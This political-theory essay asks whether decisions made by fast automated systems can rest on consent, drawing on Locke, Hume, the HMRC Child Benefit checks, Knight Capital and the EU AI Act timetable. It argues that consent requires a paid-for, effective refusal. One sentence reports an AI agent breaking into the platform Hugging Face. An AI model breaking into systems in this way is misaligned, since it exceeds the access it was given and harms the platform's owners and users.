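# Democratic consent and legitimacy when machines act faster than people can deliberate

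## Consent, legitimacy and accountability in political theory

Government by consent is the doctrine that a state may rule people only if they have in some sense agreed to it. John Locke gave the doctrine its best-known statement in seventeenth-century England, and modern democracies still appeal to it to explain why anyone should obey them. In practice, citizens consent mainly by electing representatives, who make laws that officials apply. For most of the doctrine's history, those officials worked slowly enough for the public to see what they were doing and object. Governments and companies now hand part of this work to automated systems, including AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Such systems can act at machine speed, so fast that the effects spread before the people concerned can deliberate (exchange and weigh reasons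 until they form a collective judgment). Whether decisions made at that speed can still rest on anyone's consent depends partly on the technology and partly on what consent is, who gives it and when, which political theorists have disputed for more than three hundred years.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, some of whom go on claiming after they have moved abroad. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office match airline passenger data against its list of claimants. According to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. Each time, it stopped the payment immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of residence, so a family could lose the money before it knew about the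 enquiry. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received 14 pages with over 70 questions.

Staff ran the enquiries, so the decision was not fully automated, but the data match picked the names and was unreliable on its own. Airline data record intended travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border appeared never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC first checked its payroll records for signs of a job in the UK. For the larger rollout it had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), has since told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases by late July 2026, and that roughly 14,400 of those claimants were eligible.

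Consent means permission or authorisation from people who know what they are agreeing to and could have refused. They may consent to a political system, here the arrangement under which Parliament legislates and everybody obeys. They may consent to an officeholder, as when voters elected the Parliament that passed the Digital Economy Act in 2017, which gave HMRC its legal route to the travel data. Three general elections have been held since. Or they may consent to a single decision, such as stopping a particular family's payment in a particular week, but nobody asked the claimants about that. A cross-government board had approved the wider rollout based on the pilot, but HMRC had no duty to tell the board about later changes, and officials dropped the early payroll check at what the National Audit Office calls an operational level.

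A citizen can accept the system and vote against the government, or support the checks in general and object to this one. An official who defends the suspensions by pointing to Parliament is treating consent to the system as consent to the particular decision, and Locke made the classic argument for this.

### From Locke to hypothetical consent

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody comes under political power without consenting to it, and a father cannot consent for his son. Since few people ever swear an oath to their government, Locke distinguished express consent, which is openly declared, from tacit consent, which needs no words. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highway tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so.

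Tacit and express consent also end differently. Someone who has consented only tacitly can end his obligation by selling his property and leaving, but someone who has consented expressly remains bound unless the government dissolves or formally expels him. Nor does tacit consent make anyone a member of the society. A foreigner may live his whole life under a government's protection, and owe it obedience all that time, without becoming a member.

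In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume rejected the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that staying can signal agreement only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and people born under a government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth. Most of them also could not leave, since a poor peasant knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared inferring the peasant's consent from his staying to saying that a man aboard a ship freely accepts the master's authority by remaining there, though someone carried him on board asleep and he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

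A defender of Locke can point out that tacit consent only ever grounded a duty to obey while a person stays in the country. But the man on the ship may have excellent reasons to follow the master's orders that don't depend on his consent. Those reasons concern everyone's safety and would hold whether or not he had agreed.

Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government but said it hardly ever occurred. Even in the Revolution of 1688, he noted, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He also saw that time plays a part, since a usurper succeeds partly by giving his opponents "no leisure to assemble together in a body".

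If Hume is right about the facts, a theory of consent needs another way to cover people who never agreed to anything. The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin found one in Locke's own text. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) summarises her argument that the traditional notion of consent is empty, because people live under exactly the same rule whether or not they consent. In *Obligation and Consent—II* (1966), she argued that a citizen's obligation depends on the character of the government, not on any past or present act of consent. People must obey a just government that does what governments should, but they have no such obligation to a tyranny. Pitkin called this hypothetical consent, and it doesn't require showing that the man on the ship ever agreed.

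The standard objection to hypothetical consent is that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin puts it in a passage quoted in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000). If a rule is fair, its fairness is the reason to enforce it, and the claim that I would have agreed adds nothing. Stark replies that hypothetical consent can justify principles without binding anyone as a promise does, and that it can still have a role in politics on one view of how legitimacy relates to obligation. In *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent*, Lewis (1989) agrees with the critics about obligation and would keep the idea only in a subjective form that expresses the right of actual citizens to dissent.

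Hypothetical consent is attractive for fast systems because it takes no time. An agency could act on a million people in a second and pass Pitkin's test, provided they ought to accept the act. But somebody has to work out what they ought to accept, and in practice that is often the agency itself. HMRC did something like this in its equality impact assessment before the rollout. It recognised that some eligible claimants would have their payments suspended, judged that proving eligibility would be a small administrative burden for them, and preferred this to asking every claimant to reconfirm periodically. By October claimants were describing sudden loss of income and great difficulty in proving their case. None of them could have corrected HMRC's estimate of the burden beforehand. Hypothetical consent leaves no place for effective refusal, meaning a "no" that can still change, delay or stop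 what happens, and that people can say without serious hardship.

### Which conditions of consent need time

Actual consent counts only if it meets certain conditions. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply the usual ones to automated decision systems. A person must know enough about the proposed action to reach a considered decision, and must choose voluntarily, which requires reasonable alternatives. Singh gives a longer list for computer systems that act on people's behalf. The person consenting must communicate the consent, act without coercion, hold true beliefs, be mentally fit and pay attention, and the other party must not dominate or mislead them. It makes sense to add the power to withdraw, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats as part of consent. Article 7 lets people withdraw at any time and requires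 that withdrawing be as easy as agreeing.

Informing people takes time. People cannot consent to a system they have not heard of, and Stone and Mittelstadt observe that the people affected often do not know when or how an organisation uses one. A notice can tell them, but it has to reach them first, and then they need time to read it, perhaps ask someone about it, and think. Website consent boxes show what happens when designers remove that time. Singh describes sites disclosing their terms and people clicking on whatever is offered, because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate them.

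More time does not by itself free people from coercion. A threat made a month ahead is still a threat, though a very short deadline can itself put pressure on people. Nor does more time by itself produce a real alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways an alternative can be missing. A defendant may have only one court, which uses a risk-assessment tool. Every provider in a sector may have automated. An alternative may also exist but be out of practical reach, like a school without algorithmic admissions on the far side of a city. In all three cases, somebody would have had to build or keep the other option in advance, and the people with the least money tend to have the fewest options.

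Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent affects only future processing and does not make earlier processing unlawful. If an action is complete before a person withdraws consent, they can no longer stop it.

Under its later reforms, HMRC has since March 2026 given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends anything. This is a large improvement because it gives them time to understand the letter and correct a mistake. But claimants still do not consent to the check, since they cannot decline the data match and keep the benefit. Official language easily blurs this difference between notice and consent.

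Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that individual consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, where going without the service is a reasonable choice. Recital 43 of the EU's GDPR similarly warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and names public authorities as the main example. A tax office could hardly work if each claimant could veto an eligibility check, because those with the most to hide would be the first to do so. So the consent that matters for most acts of government has to be collective.

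### Collective consent and the outvoted citizen

In Locke's account, each individual consents to join a political society, and the majority then decides for all. He argued that unanimity on every measure would be next to impossible, because illness and business keep many people away from any assembly and those who attend have clashing opinions and interests. He concluded that a society requiring unanimity would not outlast its first day.

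An outvoted citizen therefore has no personal veto, and the law still applies to her. She differs from the man on the ship in her standing in the process that produced the law and in what she can do next. Stone and Mittelstadt explain her standing in terms of equal influence. They argue that living together always constrains people, and that the real grievance is that some decide for others on unequal terms, which equal votes are supposed to prevent. After losing the vote, she can organise, persuade others, vote again, win and repeal the law.

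It is reasonable to speak of consent only because of those later chances, and each of them takes time. The losing side has to learn of the decision, find allies, and reach the next vote while there is still something worth reversing. People can wait for an election to change a tax rate, but they can't wait three weeks for grocery money.

Some groups are too small ever to win a vote, an old problem that speed makes worse. Marks reports that HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 turned out to be eligible. They were too few to decide a general election, but they telephoned and spoke to journalists, and members of Parliament took the matter up. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October and later excluded Northern Ireland claimants whose journeys took them to Ireland. This collective "no" had a real effect, and HMRC responded quickly by the standards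 of government, changing its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, but by then it had opened all 23,794 enquiries.

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people on the losing side accept a result. The phrase is best known from a 2005 book of that title by Christopher Anderson and colleagues on how defeated voters regard elections. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), who have tested an AI tool for strengthening losers' consent, define it in *AI and Collective Decisions* as whether people whose preferred outcome did not prevail still accept the decision as legitimate. They draw on earlier research that links this acceptance more to whether people think the procedure was fair than to the outcome alone. The name is slightly misleading, because losers have not given permission for anything and accept the decision only after it is made. Losers' consent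 is better understood as a willingness to keep following the rules, without which a democracy would not survive many elections.

Deliberative democrats think that earning that willingness takes argument as well as a fair count. For theorists such as Jürgen Habermas, Bernard Manin and Joshua Cohen, a vote records what people want at a given moment, and people often do not know what they want until they have heard the reasons on other sides. If the majority simply outvotes the minority, the minority has no reason to see the result as anything more than superior numbers. If both sides have argued first, the losers have at least had the chance to change minds, and the winners have had to defend their position in terms others could accept. Critics reply that few real laws have had such a hearing, so nearly all would be illegitimate under a strict version of the theory. The more modest claim, that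 a decision gains authority when those subject to it have had a chance to argue about it, is much easier to defend. It also makes legitimacy depend partly on time, because people need time to listen to one another even when software can tally their votes almost instantly.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Losers' consent is an attitude. Legitimacy, for most philosophers, is the right to rule, and people can be wrong about who has it. Their belief that a ruler has that right is called perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt trace much of the confusion between the two to readers of the sociologist Max Weber, who knowingly studied the belief rather than the right. They point out that Volkswagen and Enron had excellent reputations until their misconduct came out, and they expect the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy to be wider for automated systems, which seem objective, often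 run on secret code, and become harder to question as people depend on them more. A survey in which most people approve of an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that anyone had the right to use it. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice because losing it can force an organisation to change, as HMRC found.

Good results do not make power legitimate either, at least on Stone and Mittelstadt's view. Even if you would manage a friend's money far better than he does, that gives you no right to take it over. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may exercise power, how they exercise it and for what ends, and use "legitimacy" only for the first. Consent is one of several proposed grounds for the right to rule.

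Political scientists who study the European Union use "legitimacy" more broadly. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation in choosing what government does, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is competent, open, accountable and accessible to those with a stake in it. In her account, participation and results can sometimes compensate for each other, but a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, and a bad process can damage the legitimacy that comes from both.

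The Child Benefit case fits this scheme closely. An Act of Parliament provided the input. On the output side, HMRC estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout, having projected beforehand a return of about £14 for every pound spent. Most of the failures were in throughput: nobody made a formal risk assessment, nobody senior scrutinised the loss of the payroll check, and HMRC's own customer-service specialists had no part in writing the letters. The scheme helps locate a failure of this kind, but it is less useful for deciding whether an agency may act, because a body with impressive output figures can always present them as a substitute for permission.

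Theorists also disagree about whether automating an existing power requires new legitimation. The question arises for HMRC's matching of travel data because HMRC has long had the power to investigate claims. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that existing legitimate powers carry over, but they argue that automation often changes the power itself or the parties to the relation, and that the new relation then needs its own legitimation. Johannes Himmelreich, whom they criticise, denies that AI creates this requirement when the system using it was already coercive. The travel data case supports Stone and Mittelstadt, because Parliament evidently did not think the old power to investigate was enough. Under the Digital Economy Act, HMRC had to run a pilot before it could extend the data match, and then had to get a board's approval.

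### Accountability

When consent to a decision is weak, its defenders usually appeal to accountability, the assurance that someone will answer for it. Mark Bovens gave the most widely used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, more loosely, the press. The definition is deliberately narrow. An agency that publishes its figures to no particular audience is transparent, and one that means well may be responsible in the everyday sense, but neither is accountable on that basis alone.

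On this test HMRC did fairly well in some respects. The National Audit Office investigated and published a critical judgment. Marks wrote to the Treasury Committee on 2 September 2026 with month-by-month figures, a week before a hearing at which members could question him, and promised to carry out all the auditors' recommendations. The actor was harder to identify because HMRC had appointed no single senior official to take responsibility for the exercise, so the organisation answered as a whole for choices that particular people had made. The consequences were light. HMRC apologised and repaid what it had withheld from eligible claimants, but by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

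Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require prior consent, since an official can answer fully for an act to which no one agreed. Nor does consent guarantee accountability, because people can agree to a ruler who never answers to them. Accountability can also come long after the act. Marks's September letter came about a year after the first suspensions, and around 100 of the enquiries were still open.

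## How machine action comes to outrun public deliberation

People can still reject and reverse something a government or company has started doing if they decide before its main effects become irreversible. Deliberation time (D) runs from public notice of a proposed or current action to a collective decision that takes effect. Time to irreversibility (R) runs from the start of the action until nobody can undo its main effects. If people learn of an action as it begins and D is longer than R, their decision comes too late to change the outcome, though they can still find out who was to blame.

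D has five parts: notice has to reach the people concerned, they have to understand it, they have to discuss it, some body has to decide, and someone has to carry out the decision. Computers have shortened these parts unevenly. A message can reach millions of people in seconds, and an engineer may be able to switch a system off almost as quickly, but reading a long letter takes about as long as it did in Hume's time. Discussion is also hard to hurry because the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, as Anders Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018).

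Comparing D with R assumes that the public hears of an action just as it begins. Often people hear earlier or later than that. If L is their head start, counted as negative when the news is late, a refusal arrives in time only if

D < L + R

In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, L was at first zero or slightly negative, because HMRC stopped the payment without waiting for its letter to arrive. Suppose a family without savings could go two weeks before missing the rent. HMRC took two to four weeks from the first signs of trouble to change its process, which was too late for that family. The month's warning that HMRC now gives would leave the same family about six weeks, without anyone having to deliberate faster. R also differs between households, because back pay fully compensates a family with savings but does not undo an eviction.

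When D is longer than L + R, people can still refuse in a few ways. They can settle a rule before any case arises. They can appoint a deputy, a person or a program, with the power to refuse on their behalf within the time available. Or someone can lengthen R, for example by adding a delay before an action becomes final. All of these have to be in place before the action starts.

Speed alone is a poor test of whether an action outruns public deliberation. Banks use software to halt suspicious payments instantly, but the customer can usually have a payment released by phone. Farmers may take decades to pump an aquifer dry, and the region may still fail to agree on limits before the water is gone.

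### Three speeds

People who complain that AI moves too fast for democracy may mean the speed of a single machine action, of a system's spread through society, or of AI development itself. The relevant timescale may be seconds in one case and years in another, so a remedy for one kind of speed can be useless against another.

One well-documented case occurred at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission described it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later code change had disabled the counter that tracked when an order was complete. When the market opened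 on 1 August, the old function began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

No public could have deliberated in 45 minutes, but Knight's staff could have acted on its behalf, and much of their trouble had little to do with human reaction times. An internal system had sent them 97 emails about the fault, starting at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million. The account mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell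 where the position was coming from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.

The SEC had tried to prevent this sort of accident. A rule it adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met the rule. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not built one into the router. In October 2013, the SEC announced a $12 million penalty against Knight.

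The case also shows that people partly decide how long R is. A trade is an entry in a computer, so an exchange can cancel it if its rules allow. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Daily Maverick reported that the cancellations covered only trades at least 30 percent above or below the opening price. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, defended this limited response. She saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market, and said the firm had to bear it. A more generous rule would have given Knight a longer R at the expense of everyone who had traded with it and since acted on those trades.

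The spread of a system is harder to date. Its R ends roughly when people can no longer do without the system, because they have reorganised their work around it and given up the alternatives. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. Jan Zielonka (2023), in *The challenge of instant democracy*, remarks that it is now easier to imagine a world without democracy than one without the internet. Some AI products have spread very fast by historical standards. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. Kees van Kersbergen cites this figure in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, a research proposal on whether democracies can keep up.

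AI developers may move on to a new kind of system before a legislature has finished debating the previous one. Development can also be irreversible. Sandberg lists the release of information among the acts that nobody can take back, and a developer who publishes a model's files is releasing information.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets us compare the pace of law with the pace at which AI develops and spreads. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the text focused on particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and many agents. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add such rules to a bill they were already considering.

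The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied six months later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches of those duties or fine anyone for them for another year, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission gained those powers on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act and days after news that an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

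The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, come later still. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, told its members that the Parliament and ministers had formally adopted a postponement in June, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a delay from August 2027 to August 2028. So the duties did not yet protect anyone rejected for a job by software in the autumn of 2026, even though the Commission had proposed them before ChatGPT existed.

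Deliberation explains only part of this delay. Of the 63 months between the proposal and the new powers, the last 24 came after the law was in force. Companies and regulators needed some of that time to prepare, but it belongs to the execution part of D, and legislators could have shortened it without cutting any debate. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, moved quickly once it had its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including one set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Staffing may limit how far it can go, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

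Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the AI Office was briefing the Act's Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research. This suggests how far AI development had moved since the Act was proposed, while the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were still more than a year away.

### What speed does to a decision

Speed also changes the decisions themselves. In *Decision Time* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Susser distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed. Duration is how long a judgment takes, timing is when it falls in relation to the thing judged, frequency is how often someone is judged, and lived time is how all this feels to the person judged.

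A fast system can decide before the relevant evidence exists. Susser imagines a post reading "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" that a moderation filter would very likely remove. Later posts might show that the recipient is a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. A better filter would not solve this, because those posts have not been written when it decides.

Software can also decide early enough to prevent an act instead of punishing it afterwards. A content filter can block a message after someone clicks "post" but before anyone else sees it. This makes refusal harder, whatever the length of D. Other users never see what the filter removed and may not know there is anything to object to, so L can be minus infinity.

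Automated decisions become harder to refuse as they become more frequent. American credit bureaus once updated a borrower's score about monthly, and they now adjust it constantly. If someone disputes a score and wins after three weeks, the bureau will already have replaced it many times, possibly using the same bad data. Susser adds that constant assessment gives people less time to notice a misstep and correct it. His remarks on lived time are more speculative, as he admits, but he makes a reasonable case that people need time to think about a decision before they can accept or resist it, which they don't have when decisions come too fast to notice.

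Organisations give some people more time than others. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook gave politicians and celebrities a slower review by better-trained staff before removing their posts, while ordinary users got the fast system and its errors. Some American lenders fit cars, mainly those of borrowers with poor credit, with devices that remotely disable the car as soon as a payment is late, while borrowers with good credit get time to catch up. Susser calls this a problem of temporal fairness. It means a society can have plenty of time for deliberation on average while some of its members have almost none.

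Sandberg distinguishes two kinds of gap. A "cybernetic gap" is a gap in speed between a computation and whoever is supposed to control it. An "ethical gap" is a gap between the computation and the society that has to set its goals. Knight had a cybernetic gap, because everyone there agreed that the router should not be buying billions of dollars of unwanted shares, but they could not stop it soon enough. Better machinery can close such a gap. Japan's earthquake warning system, for example, stops trains before the shock wave reaches them, and passengers would want it to do so without a vote.

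An ethical gap remains even when the controls work perfectly, because people have not yet worked out what they want the system to do. HMRC could stop or restart a family's payment whenever it chose, but nobody had settled with the claimants how many eligible families it was acceptable to cut off in order to catch the ineligible ones. A faster controller does not answer that question, and may make things worse by carrying out an unexamined answer more efficiently.

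Sandberg's bleakest example, a nuclear missile launch, combines both gaps. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is barely enough time for the two leaders to telephone each other. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes. With so little time, leaders have to rely on what Sandberg calls "cached" actions, which they planned in advance and can start quickly. He also warns that waiting in a dangerous situation can be riskier than acting, and that a decision made before the relevant information arrives is a guess, however fast the computer.

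### Does speed favour the executive?

Political theorists worried about speed before AI systems were making many decisions. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman argued that the separation of powers rests on assumptions about time. Legislatures are supposed to work slowly and make stable laws for the future, courts to look back at past events, and the executive to act quickly in the present. When economic and social life speeds up, laws go out of date sooner and more problems seem to need an immediate answer, so power drifts towards the executive.

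The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa offers a broader theory of why life speeds up, arguing that technology, social change and the pace of everyday life each accelerate the others. People short of time adopt time-saving technology, which changes how they work and live, and they end up busier. Governments then face more decisions with less time for each. On Van Kersbergen's reading, democracies must either bypass their own procedures to act quickly or follow them and solve problems badly.

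The theory fits a good deal of what has happened. Zielonka describes Swiss authorities arranging the merger of the country's two largest banks practically over a weekend. HMRC officials dropped a safeguard affecting thousands of families without going back to the board that had approved the scheme, let alone to Parliament. But examples like these are easy to collect. Van Kersbergen, who is sympathetic to the theory, concedes that it lacks causal and empirical precision. Rosa's three kinds of acceleration cause one another in a circle, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his account. Van Kersbergen proposes to measure acceleration and its effects in eight democracies, but until somebody does, the drift of power to the executive remains a plausible hypothesis with some good examples.

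Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is weak support for optimism, though, because the law handed power to the president, and Susser notes that presidents were still using that power more than two decades later. The EU offers a better example of quick legislation. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. The amendments adopted in June included a ban, which applies from December, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most people already agreed that such images were wrong, so legislators had few ethical questions to settle.

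Government is often slow for reasons other than deliberation, though defenders of slow government also tend to assume that deliberation takes up the time. Zielonka complains that urgent matters get bogged down in partisan squabbles in parliaments and courts, and Susser compares the procedures of the US Senate to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does something simple in an absurdly complicated way. A bill that waits eight months because one faction will not schedule a vote has not had eight months of discussion. Removing such delays would shorten D and do very little harm to democracy.

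Obstruction is hard to tell from refusal while it is happening. Effective refusal includes the power to delay, and a minority that cannot win a vote may have no other power. A senator holding up a bill may be stalling for a donor or giving constituents time to find out what is in it. A fair compromise is to protect the time people need for notice, understanding and discussion, but allow much less time for queues before a vote and the phase-in after it.

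Those reforms would mostly help a legislature keep up with the development and spread of AI systems, where R can run to years and cutting D from five years to one could make a real difference. They would help almost not at all with single actions. The EU's ban on sexual images took about five months from investigation to adoption, which is fast for a parliament, but Knight's router did its damage in 45 minutes.

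## The argument that consent requires paying for refusal

People can stop something that takes 45 minutes only if they have prepared to stop it. Somebody with the authority and the means to halt the system has to be watching it. There also has to be a working fallback, such as a manual process, or halting the system may do more harm than letting it run. These preparations cost money before anything goes wrong and go mostly unused until then, so governments and companies are tempted to leave them out and still tell the public that it has agreed to what the system does.

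On one view, a society that gives in to this temptation can no longer credibly say that it governs by consent. The argument has five steps:

1. People consent to an action only if they have an effective refusal, a timely "no" that they can afford.
2. When a system acts at machine speed, the people it affects have no effective refusal unless someone builds one and keeps it working.
3. Building and maintaining an effective refusal costs money, time and the benefits of acting sooner.
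4. A society that will not bear those costs therefore has no effective refusal over what the system does.
5. So that society cannot credibly claim that people consent to what the system does.

The argument has no single author, but parts of it have appeared in print. *Informed Refusal* (2016), by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, observes that the medical idea of informed consent ties receiving information to granting permission, and asks what has become of the informed "no". Benjamin studied "biodefectors", who resist being drawn into scientific and medical projects, and argued that their refusals raise questions of justice that a concern for individual autonomy misses. *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* (Lubin and Beny, 2026) asks of any automated system whether a person can decline it and still take part in ordinary life. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), a long survey of American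 law, comes closest to the argument's point about cost. It finds that lawmakers keep accepting forms of consent that everyone knows are poor, partly because better ones would cost too much.

### Whether consent needs a possible "no"

Locke described a case that is awkward for the argument's first step. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he imagined that someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays willingly, although he could not leave if he tried. People can, it seems, be content with something they had no power to refuse.

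But being content is different from giving consent. Consent gives someone else permission, and the man never gave anyone permission to lock the door, even if he enjoyed the evening. An observer also can't tell whether he stays because he likes the company or because he has tried the door and found it locked. His host could find out by unlocking it, but until then has no grounds for saying that the guest agreed to stay.

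So even someone who thinks Locke's man privately consents should accept a weaker version of the argument, that his host cannot prove it. Many families on Child Benefit may approve of HMRC checking claims against travel data, since they would rather not pay for other people's fraud. HMRC cannot infer this from their silence, because they had no way to decline. Lazar (2024) makes a similar point about political power in general in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. People's compliance indicates at least a minimal endorsement of whoever governs them if they could have resisted, but it is very little evidence of endorsement if they could not.

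Levinson and Pozen point out that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing, although its moral quality varies by degree. The option to refuse also varies in quality. A month to object is better than a day, and an opt-out that costs £5 is better than one that costs £500. The argument therefore needs a threshold for how good the option to refuse must be, and Lubin and Beny's seems about right for benefits, banking and employment. A photo filter easily meets that threshold because anyone can live without one.

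### Refusal as a by-product of slow government

People have always found ways to resist governments that did nothing to help them resist, and Lazar offers a good explanation of why someone should now have to build refusal on purpose. Some practices have what he calls accidental virtues, which are moral benefits that a practical limitation produces without deliberate effort. His example is insurance. As long as nobody can predict who will be unlucky, insurance works only if the lucky subsidise the unlucky. If genetic sequencing lets insurers tell the two groups apart, they can cover the lucky without that subsidy, and society then has to restore the lost fairness deliberately and pay for it.

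On Lazar's account, law has two accidental virtues. It is public, because a state that cannot afford to police everybody needs most people to comply voluntarily, and they can't comply with a law they have never heard of. Once a law is public, people can criticise it. Law is also resistible, because people can disobey it, and do so openly in the hope that others will join them.

Software that acts directly on people can enforce rules without anyone publishing them or choosing to obey them. Lazar imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody there can break a rule, so the designers never have to tell anyone what the rules are. No real system controls people's options so completely, and skilled hackers get round many of them. But HMRC can already suspend a family's payments without the family's cooperation.

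A navigation app, by contrast, can work out a route in a millisecond, and the driver can still ignore it. Nobody had to build a way to refuse, because the driver is steering. If the software also drives the car, someone has to install a means of overruling it. The second step of the argument therefore holds for fast systems that act on people without needing their help, but it is too strong for systems that only advise them.

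### What it means to pay

According to an unsigned essay, *Why Consentful AI Is Expensive*, a system that respects consent over time would have to keep checking whether an old agreement still fits the circumstances, hold back when the answer is unclear, be able to undo its actions, and keep records good enough to explain them. The essay has no figures, and its comparison of cheap AI with dumping chemicals in a river is mostly rhetoric, but the requirements are sensible and each uses staff, computing power or time.

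The same essay argues that this expense is worthwhile because irreversible systems only delay their costs until they fail. A working shutdown, for example, could have saved Knight Capital most of its losses. But if a system rarely fails, maintaining idle safeguards for years might cost more than the occasional accident. The argument about consent assumes only that somebody has to pay for safeguards at the start, whether or not they save money overall.

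It matters who bears the burden of refusal. A government can give everyone the right to refuse but leave the burden to those who use that right, as the United States does with plea bargaining. A defendant who turns down a plea bargain can have a trial, but risks a much heavier sentence if convicted. Levinson and Pozen report that Chief Justice Warren Burger said in 1970 that the courts could cope only if at least 90 percent of defendants pleaded guilty. The legal scholar Michelle Alexander has since proposed that defendants "crash the justice system" by insisting on trials. Her plan could work because the public has promised every defendant a trial but funded only enough trials for roughly one in ten.

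An agency could do the same with a fast system. Suppose it lets a million claimants opt out of automated assessment but keeps only five people to assess claims by hand, each handling ten a day. If 2% of claimants opted out, the last of them would wait 400 working days. Any one claimant would be free to refuse, but only as long as hardly anyone else did. The number of people who could refuse at once before the alternative broke down is therefore a useful measure of what a society has paid for.

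The law partly determines how hard it is to refuse. In the first half of the twentieth century, the American legal scholars Robert Hale and Morris Cohen argued that workers accepted bad contracts because property law left them few other ways to live. Levinson and Pozen recount their conclusion that the law was enforcing agreements made under pressure that it had helped create. Legislators who let a company run the only available service, or let it close its last staffed office, also make it harder to refuse. The burden falls on the person who refuses, so it never appears in a public budget.

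### Unwilling and unable

The argument is about societies that *will not* pay to make refusal possible, but sometimes no amount of money would be enough. India and Pakistan, for example, could not buy time for a public debate once a missile is on its way. People there cannot effectively refuse at the moment of launch, and neither government is to blame for the short flight time.

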